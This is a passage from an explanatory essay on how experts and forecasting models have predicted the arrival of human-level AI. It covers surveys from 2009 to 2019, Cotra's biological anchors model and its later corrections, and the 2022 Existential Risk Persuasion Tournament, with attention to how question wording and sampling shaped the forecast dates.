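AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers how bias and expertise would each show up in the predictions. If AGI researchers were optimistic about their own projects, their predicted waits for AGI might all be shorter by the same fraction. If optimists were more likely to enter the field, late dates would be scarce. If the researchers had real expertise, their dates might cluster or avoid years they knew to be wrong. In practice these patterns look much alike, and the existing predictions roughly fit all of them.

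TOP100 is the better evidence because, in Muehlhauser's judgement, it was the only survey sample up to then that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not dominated by enthusiasts for human-level AI, and was selected by an objective rule. Its median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, so the mid-century date does not depend on respondents from the AGI conferences. But that median comes from 29 people, who were older than the average academic. The list was also based on citations over all years, which favours long careers, so it may have missed younger researchers who were then changing the field.

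The other 71 did not reply, and their views could have differed from those of the researchers who did. Researchers who find the question foolish are less likely to fill in a form about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

Müller and Bostrom checked whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer, which three did. The one from PT-AI gave a later even-chance year than that group's median, though one of the paper's comparisons implies 2083 and the other 2103. The two from TOP100 gave earlier years than their group's median and mean, averaging 2025. Müller and Bostrom found no support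 for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but added that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment".

The check is too weak to settle the matter. Even if 60% of the silent TOP100 researchers expected a date after 2050, two of them picked at random would both name an earlier year about one time in six. The two who answered were also not a random pair, because 15 of the 17 did not answer even under pressure, and those with the most contempt for the question were presumably the least likely to reply. With 71 of the hundred missing, the median for the whole list could in principle have been almost any year.

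The invitation may have further skewed the sample toward people interested in AI timelines, because it told researchers that the subject was the future of AI and that the answers would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom did ask people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the later ESPAI surveys tried to reduce this bias by obscuring the topic in the invitation and paying people to respond.

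The three polls are decent evidence that many informed people in the early 2010s thought human-level AI about as likely as not by mid-century, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. Muehlhauser suspected that the well-known extrapolations of computing power by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had strongly influenced expert opinion. If so, some respondents may have been repeating a date they had read rather than reaching one independently. Muehlhauser himself thought that people knew "very little" about HLMI timelines, and his 70% range ran from 10 to 120 years.

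### How the result became "experts agree"

The simplification began before Müller and Bostrom's survey. In February 2010 Goertzel and colleagues presented the AGI-09 poll in *h+ Magazine* with two others, the AI@50 vote of 2006 and a 2007 online poll in which the futurist Bruce Klein collected 888 responses. They wrote that all three suggested that many informed people thought human-level AI likely "around the middle of this century, and plausibly even sooner". That fairly describes Klein's poll and their own, but not the AI@50 vote, in which 82% had said "more than 50 years" or "never". Five days later Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) repeated the mid-century line, attributing it to a survey of 21 people and leaving out the AI@50 vote.

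Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the later survey to a much larger audience in 2014. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide for people discussing the book, summarises its dates as the combined medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 from surveys of "AI researchers". The sample also included philosophers and psychologists, and the most-cited researchers gave a median of 2050 rather than the combined 2040. When the book was new, the NZ Herald described the same results as the "best predictions" of the AI research community, although Müller and Bostrom had written that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

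In 2015 the popular blog Wait But Why said the survey had covered "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences", and an Ogilvy presentation later reproduced the passage. The survey received 170 responses, and the EETN and TOP100 groups were not drawn from conferences. The blog also spelled out HLMI as "Human Level Machine Intelligence" and treated it as AGI, which changed a forecast about most professions into one about matching people in general.

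Another press account turned the survey's probabilities into shares of researchers, claiming that about 10% of AI researchers believed human-level AI would arrive within ten years and that nearly all expected it by the end of the century. In *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, an online discussion of the article, one reader objected that the survey had actually found that half of the researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022. Another thought the article's figure could be right if it came from a graph in the paper showing what proportion of experts had reached each level of confidence by a given year. The article's claim implies that a minority of researchers were confident HLMI would arrive within ten years, whereas the first reader's version could be true even if none were.

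Even careful summaries of these polls contain errors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for the whole sample, and so hides the ten-year difference between the most-cited researchers and the AGI group. It also gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 was the number of people who replied.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni ran his own poll, in which 67.5% of respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and he took this to refute Bostrom. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the two results were consistent, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had also put an even chance of human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, more than 25 years away. Russell himself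 had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Similar opinions could therefore be reported as experts expecting human-level AI by mid-century or as experts expecting nothing soon.

The retellings also tended to omit Bostrom's view that the experts should have given more weight to a longer wait. In a passage that *Superintelligence reading group 2* quotes from the book, he wrote that a 10% chance of HLMI still not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, "seems too low".

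## Surveys of machine-learning researchers from 2016 to 2019

The polls of 2009 to 2013 relied heavily on people who already had an interest in human-level AI. Four surveys between 2016 and 2019 instead questioned researchers who had published at or attended large AI conferences. The years by which they gave machines a 50% chance of reaching the level asked about ranged from 2028 to 2138. Much of that range comes from differences in what the questions required machines to do.

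### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts and researchers from Oxford and Yale ran the first ESPAI in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also compares the respondents with a random sample of the researchers who did not reply. The non-respondents had worked in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6) and had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700). These differences probably had little effect on the forecast date, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

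The respondents' averaged forecast gave HLMI, in the strong sense that covers every task, a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey. For FAOL, which covers every occupation, the chance was 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2138, 122 years after the survey. 2025 has passed without HLMI, an outcome the forecast had given a 90% chance.

The forecast date for HLMI was later than in most earlier surveys, although machine learning had advanced quickly in the meantime. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace calls this surprising, but less so because her team had set a higher standard for HLMI. They had worried that people in earlier surveys had a fairly low level of performance in mind.

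### Every task before every occupation

The survey randomly assigned each respondent either to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or to a set of questions about jobs that ended with one about full automation of labor (FAOL). It also gave some respondents fixed-probability wording and others fixed-year wording.

The HLMI group made its forecast immediately after reading the definition. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the jobs group answered other questions before forecasting FAOL. They estimated when machines could take over four occupations, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that one too. The table gives the median answers, before any curve fitting.

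| What machines could do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| The late occupation each respondent named | 100 | 0% | 3.5% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

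If the answers were coherent, the dates for HLMI and FAOL would nearly coincide. A baker mixes dough, judges when a loaf is done, orders flour and serves customers. Deciding what to do next is also a task. If machines can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than a person, they can do the baker's job. The same is true of every other occupation, so HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. It could arrive somewhat later if "every task" includes things that are nobody's job.

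Respondents instead put full automation of labor (FAOL) 77 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on the averaged curves. They even expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before machines could do the single job of AI researcher. Among respondents given the fixed-year wording, the median estimate of the chance within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

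The year 2138 deserves little weight. Respondents given the fixed-year wording gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years away, and the typical probability at 50 years was only 3%. Most of the rise to 50% by 2138 comes from the shape of the gamma curve that the analysts fitted. But the gap between HLMI and FAOL does not depend on the curve, because respondents who named a year put FAOL 50 years later.

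### Explanations for the gap

Respondents were randomly assigned to the two sets of questions, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the different answers. Something about the questions affected the answers, but the experiment can't isolate it because the two versions differed in their definitions, assumptions and preceding questions. In *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers several possible causes and finds none completely satisfactory.

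Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people in the jobs group might have allowed for a war or some other collapse. They gave FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years, while the HLMI group gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40. For disruption alone to turn 30% into 3%, the chance of avoiding it could be no more than 10%, since 0.1 × 30% = 3%. The calculation is rough because these are medians from separate groups, but disruption could explain the gap only if researchers thought it very likely. The former employee points out that even Covid did not set AI back by decades.

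Another possibility is that "full automation of labor" made people think of machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. They would then be predicting that employers would still hire people for half a century or more after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The questions about single jobs came with the same instruction, so this reading should have delayed those dates too. Yet the same group gave a 50% chance that machines could take over truck driving within ten years and shop work within fourteen, which would be very early dates for replacing the workers.

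Respondents may also have thought of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as including vague responsibilities that nobody has written down. That would explain the late date for AI researchers. It also fits a warning from AI Impacts against comparing "math research", which the survey presented as a narrow task, with the occupation of AI researcher. Another possibility, that people took tasks to be mental and occupations to be partly physical, so that the gap reflected slow progress in robotics, fits the forecasts less well. Manual jobs should then have come last, but AI research came well after surgery, truck driving and shop work.

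The list of jobs may also explain the gap. People asked about FAOL had just picked the hardest occupation they could think of, so they had a difficult case in mind, and the HLMI group did not. If this caused the gap, the date for FAOL should be close to the date for that occupation. The dates were close, at 90 years for FAOL and 100 for the occupation, though slightly inconsistent, since FAOL should not come before the automation of any occupation. The HLMI date should also move later if the same list came first, but nobody tested this in 2016.

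The former employee suggests a related effect in the other direction, in which easy examples of tasks lead respondents to give earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This cannot explain the 2016 result, because the questions about narrow tasks came near the end of the questionnaire, long after the questions about HLMI.

Another possible explanation is that many respondents had no settled forecast and made up an answer on the spot. If so, even wording changes that make no logical difference should change the forecasts, as happened with the two ways of asking about probability. People who named a year gave machines an even chance of doing an AI researcher's job within 50 years, but people who named a probability gave the same event a 10% chance. *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the survey, suggests something similar. It questions whether respondents really had in mind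 some unlisted job that would take 40 years longer to automate than AI research, and suggests that the gap may have come from framing and misunderstanding.

If respondents improvised their answers, that would explain why the dates shift easily, but not why they shifted so far in one direction. Also, 39% of those asked said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

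A reader of the former employee's article suggested instead that people put FAOL very far off because they would rather not contemplate an AI takeover, and automating every job, including those of chief executives and political leaders, would amount to one. But HLMI includes the same decisions, so respondents would have had to notice the implication in one question and miss it in the other.

The list of jobs seems the best supported of these causes. The lack of settled forecasts and a narrow idea of what a task is probably added to its effect. To separate the three, a survey organiser would have to change one feature of the questions at a time.

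### Region, seniority and citations

Respondents' HLMI forecasts differed most clearly by where they had studied as undergraduates. The combined forecast was 30 years (2046) for the 68 who had studied in Asia and 74 years (2090) for the 64 who had studied in North America. The gap was similar between those who had studied in China (28 years) and those who had studied in the United States (76 years).

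In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents' region of origin remained a strong predictor of their forecasts after controlling for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. Of those four factors, only question wording had a statistically significant effect. The paper does not explain the regional difference. Many respondents from Asia were working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the place where they worked is not an obvious explanation.

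Respondents from Asia and North America disagreed much less about events they expected sooner. Their forecasts differed by less than half a year for automating the work of truck drivers and by about ten years for surgeons and shop workers. For the work of AI researchers, respondents from Europe rather than Asia gave the earliest date, 80 years away, compared with 109 for Asia and 124 for North America.

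Few of the researchers seem to have known how much their forecasts differed. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

### Walsh's experts and non-experts

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date was too early because so many of their respondents worked on AGI. In January and February 2017 he put Müller and Bostrom's question, with its weaker definition of HLMI, to 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 roboticists. He also collected 548 responses from readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, who found the survey through an article about a poker-playing program.

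The median even-chance year was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. The readers' median was over two decades earlier than either expert group's and close to Müller and Bostrom's combined 2040. Walsh concluded in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the public might have more time to prepare for automation than it feared. But his readers differed from the general public, since about 85% had a degree and they had chosen to read about AI beating people at poker.

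Walsh's respondents picked from a list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he arrived at 2061 by interpolating between the two. The four-year gap between his AI authors and his roboticists is therefore well below what the method can reliably distinguish.

The paper on the 2016 survey described his question as almost identical to its own, and concluded from the agreement that its date was not peculiar to machine-learning researchers. But the 2016 survey asked about every task, while he asked only about most professions, so his date should have been earlier.

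The order of Walsh's questions may partly explain why it wasn't. Before his respondents reached HLMI, they judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. On average, the AI authors thought 31 were at risk and 39 were not. If a list of jobs led respondents to give later dates for FAOL in the 2016 survey, Walsh's much longer list could have had a similar effect on the dates for HLMI. His respondents may also have paid little attention to the definition.

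### Half, 90% and 99% of paid tasks

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) used a question closer to the popular claim about "many complex human tasks". They asked what share of the tasks that people are currently paid to do could feasibly be automated, and avoided terms such as AGI. A lawyer's job might still exist, for example, even if AI could do half of the tasks in it. AI had to match a typical human at each task but did not have to be cheaper.

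They approached attendees at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were ICML and IJCAI, large general conferences held one after the other in Stockholm, and the third was a smaller event in Prague on human-level AI. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague.

The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The survey's definition of these tasks did not list which ones to count, so nobody can tell whether the estimate for 2023 was right.

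The median date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing 50% of tasks was 2028, ten years away. For 90% of tasks it was 2043, 25 years away, and for 99% it was 2068, 50 years away. "Many complex tasks" is probably closest to the 90% level, although that level also includes simple tasks. The typical respondent was far from certain when AI would reach it, giving a 10% chance within ten years and a 90% chance only after fifty.

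These dates allow for any number of separate systems, each doing different tasks. Respondents also estimated when a single broadly capable system could do the same work. Requiring a single system added seven and a half years at the 90% level and nothing to the median at the 99% level. Perhaps respondents thought that reaching 99% would require a general system anyway.

The survey's wording and its treatment of extreme answers probably made the dates earlier. All of these forecasts used fixed-probability wording, which had produced earlier dates in 2016. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also discarded answers of more than 5,000 years, which they interpreted as "never". At the 99% level, 15 people had given at least one such answer, about one in eleven of those who finished the survey. Only six did so for 90% of tasks, so including their answers would hardly change the 2043 date.

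### The 2019 survey

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS). They used 289 answers to their question about when AI would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2060.

The 2019 survey was also the first of its kind to recontact earlier respondents. Answers to the original HLMI question could be matched across the two surveys for 49 people from 2016. The group's forecast date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Only about three years had passed, so the expected wait had grown, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

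The 2019 respondents were much more optimistic about particular achievements than the 2016 respondents. They expected an AI-written bestseller about 25 years earlier, and an AI that could match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition about 29 years earlier, even though the 2019 criterion required that somebody had achieved the feat publicly and the 2016 criterion only that it was feasible. Yet the forecast date for human-level machines did not change, and respondents who expected the individual milestones early showed no significant tendency to expect human-level AI early. If researchers had based their date for human-level AI on their dates for nearer milestones, it should have moved as well.

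The table sets the four surveys side by side.

| Survey | Sample | What machines must do | Even-chance year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | Machine-learning authors (352 across all questions) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | The same sample, in the jobs group | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI authors | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
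| Walsh, 2017 | 101 roboticists | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 548 non-experts | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 50% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2028 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same attendees | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
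| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | The same attendees | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 machine-learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 respondents from 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2076 |

### The bar and the group

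In this period, forecast dates usually depended more on how the milestone was defined than on which experts answered. Raising the threshold from half of all paid tasks to 99% added 40 years in one survey, while the forecasts of AI authors and roboticists who answered the same question were four years apart. In the 2016 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 74 years to the forecast of respondents who had studied in Asia and about 95 years to that of respondents who had studied in North America. The gap between the two groups was large but still smaller, at 44 years for the task question (HLMI) and 64 years for the occupation question (FAOL).

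The 40-year gap in the 2018 survey is better evidence of the effect of a higher standard than the longer gap in the 2016 survey. FAOL is, if anything, the easier of the two events in the 2016 survey, so its later date reflects how people understood the question and not a higher standard. The standard did rise in the 2018 survey, but respondents saw the three levels in ascending order, and those who had said ten years for half of the tasks could hardly give the same answer for 99%. Asking a separate group about each level might have produced dates closer together.

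Comparing different surveys weakens the result further. Walsh's survey set a much lower bar than the 2016 survey, yet both produced 2061. Respondents seem to take account of how high a bar is mainly when they are also asked about another one. Forecasts also varied between groups of experts. In the 2018 survey, people at the Prague conference on human-level AI expected to wait only about half as long for AI to do 90% of tasks as those surveyed in Stockholm, after allowing for their jobs and where they lived. Raising the level from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the expected wait, so the difference between the groups was proportionally about as large as the difference between the levels.

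The dates 2043 and 2060 are the hardest to reconcile, since both are for roughly 90% of paid work. Question wording could account for a good part of the difference. In 2018, all respondents made these forecasts by naming the year for a given probability. Only some were asked this way in 2019, and the wording shortened their expected waits considerably. (Zhang and colleagues put the reduction at 57%, but their coefficient of −0.570 is on a logarithmic scale and works out at about 43%.) If the combined wait of 41 years is the geometric mean of the waits under the two wordings, the respondents who named a year would have given about 31 years, or 2050. The attendees from Prague and the slightly lower standard in the 2018 question might explain much of the rest.

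## A computing-power model and a forecasting tournament that also pointed to mid-century

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date rather than ask experts for one. She estimated how much computation it would take to build a system comparable to a human brain, and when developers could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. Two years later, experts and proven forecasters debated AI for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and the experts gave similar dates.

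### Moravec's and Kurzweil's method

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) summarises a simpler calculation from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec used what was known about the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 (ten trillion) operations per second. From past growth in computing power, he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then.

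Ray Kurzweil and others also based their forecasts on the price of computing. Cotra told Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast in 2021 that they expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000 or $10,000, which put it between 2010 and 2030.

Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the computing power needed to find the right program. In modern machine learning, developers find the program by training a network, which takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Cotra mainly added an estimate of the computation needed for training.

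### The biological anchors model, step by step

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, she estimated when a developer could afford to train one model that would have this effect if many copies were put to work. A "virtual human" able to do any remote job would be enough, though she thought a slightly less capable model might do.

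The first step is to estimate how much computation the brain does. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, with a central estimate of 10^15. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second and performs roughly one operation each time. Neurons may do further work internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so this would dominate only if a neuron's work took over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse's. Human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's (cameras, for example, still compare poorly with eyes), so Cotra raised the figure tenfold, to 10^16.

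The second step converts this into the computation needed for training. It depends heavily on what Cotra called the horizon length, the time a system must act before it learns whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, a program learning the video game StarCraft after a ten-minute match, and someone solving a hard textbook problem perhaps after an hour. The total is the operations per second multiplied by the horizon length and the number of attempts. In *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander uses round numbers that imply about 10^14 attempts. Training then takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 operations with a one-second horizon, and 10^33 with a horizon of 1,000 seconds.

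Cotra did not know which horizon was right, or whether this was the best comparison with biology, so she used six "anchors" and gave each a weight. The table gives the medians from *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
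| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

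Epoch AI reports 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long horizon, while Alexander reports the reverse. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 operations per second over about 10^9 seconds of growing up, for a total of 10^24 operations. That is only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which was far below human level. Cotra raised the estimate to 10^28 and still gave it little weight, because machines had always needed much more practice than people to learn a task. The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 operations per second for each animal. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, which is a defensible simplification because tiny animals vastly outnumber the rest.

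In the third and fourth steps, Cotra converted the requirement into a cost and forecast when someone could pay it. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

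The last step gives a probability for each year. For 2050, Cotra estimated the largest training run anyone could afford, then added up the probability that the computation required would be no larger than that, which came to about 47%. The same calculation gave about 8% for 2030 and 78% for 2100. The probability passed 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her most aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her most conservative ones 2090. Cotra (2020) released the work for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

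### How the growth rate changes the date

In a simplified example, the date depends mainly on how much more computation is needed and how fast the affordable amount grows. Suppose that in 2020 a transformative system needs ten billion times more computation than anyone can afford. Ten billion is about 2^33, so the gap closes after 33 doublings of the computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms. If that amount doubles every year, the gap closes around 2053; if it doubles every six months, around 2037.

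An error in the size of the gap changes the forecast date much less. If the brain does ten times more computation than Carlsmith thought, the gap takes 3.3 more doublings to close, which adds about three years at one doubling a year. This is why Cotra's requirements could differ by many orders of magnitude and still give dates mostly within this century.

Alexander tested the model by changing several assumptions at once. He put more weight on the lifetime anchor, dropped the long horizon, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed faster algorithmic progress but a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but the changes partly cancelled out, so the test shows little about how far the median would move if several growth rates were wrong in the same direction.

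### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In an invented dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that we cannot infer from the brain's computation how much a different design would need. He said the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his account, Moravec had a graph of the first but almost nothing on the other two, and ignorance of either was enough to make the forecast unreliable.

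Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough designer could match the brain with less computation. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, and some tasks take much less computation that way. A fast serial machine can also imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Forecasters still can't tell from this how much computation a better design would save. Alexander compares the problem to a Victorian noticing that the moon travels through space and concluding that a spaceship must be as big as the moon.

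One reply is that the brain-based figures are useful as an upper limit. The brain shows that some design works with that much computation, and training one enormous network is an unusually wasteful way to find one, so the true requirement is probably lower. Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, called the model the best available method for a best guess in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, but in the title of his follow-up for sceptics he described it as "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it makes the 2050 median less important, because a bound can be sound even if the median is decades off.

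Cotra argued that computing power was a better basis for a forecast than AI's current abilities, because computation can at least be counted. Many people extrapolate from those abilities, but they disagree about how to measure them. She had heard that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go, and also that it had solved vision, hearing and language and so had only a couple of years to go.

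Yudkowsky's objection gained some support in 2022, when researchers training the Chinchilla language model found that networks do best with more data for their size than Cotra had assumed. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader pointed out that an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or sensing twice as much. Brains may therefore be larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, and a smaller network with more data might match them. Another reader disagreed, because people reach their level of skill with far less text than language models need.

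Critics also questioned how Cotra combined the anchors. David Roodman mainly criticised the draft's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Statisticians with two estimates of the same quantity usually give more weight to the more precise one, which narrows the range. Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and spread her probability over them, which keeps the range wide. This makes sense if at most one anchor is right, but the weights are then a matter of judgement, and most of the criticism she received was about them. She found that giving every anchor the same weight hardly changed the median but did change the probability of AI within five or ten years.

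### The 2022 revision and what proved wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she no longer pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. She came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. The Chinchilla result was a reason for a later date, since it implied that a brain-sized network would need more data.

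In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to the Bio Anchors model that added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. John Crox reviewed the successor's inputs in 2025, comparing them with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections for the next few years. Alexander drew on that review in March 2026, when he returned to Bio Anchors in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

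Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimated 200%. According to Alexander, they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimated 10.7-fold.

In the ten-billion-times example, growth of 3.6 times a year closes the gap in 2038. Correcting only the algorithmic part moves that date to about 2031, and correcting everything moves it to about 2030. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

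Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had "spent the least time thinking about". She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed benchmark. But even without this adjustment, efficiency would improve by only about 70% a year. Later research found that estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that progress is slower on easy tasks where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

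The error was so damaging partly because the model didn't allow for uncertainty in the growth rates. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the model overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for falling prices and algorithmic efficiency. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. With ranges, the model's estimated chance of transformative AI by 2030 would probably have been higher than 8%.

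Yudkowsky's prediction that 2050 was too late now looks sound. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would invent something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding sooner, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has yet appeared. The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. It assumes that effective computation will keep growing as fast as Epoch AI projects and that the biological anchors are roughly the right size, which nobody can check until AI of this kind exists. Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this shows only that it agrees with other forecasts.

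### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT in 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts, but many specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Participants worked through four stages, discussing the questions in teams and revising their own forecasts until 31 October. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

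The organisers couldn't check forecasts for 2050 in time to reward the forecasters, so they scored answers to distant questions by how well they predicted what other skilled forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, rests on the idea that people trying to guess a well-informed group's answer will look for the most defensible one.

The tournament had two main questions about the arrival of advanced AI. One was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed, which left the definition to him. The other was when a single system would do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test with a judge trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The table gives the median answers from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

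| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Even-chance year for the four abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Only the experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by around mid-century. The superforecasters gave it about a 20% chance by 2050, and a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% around 2077. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the AGI question, and just five of them specialised in AI.

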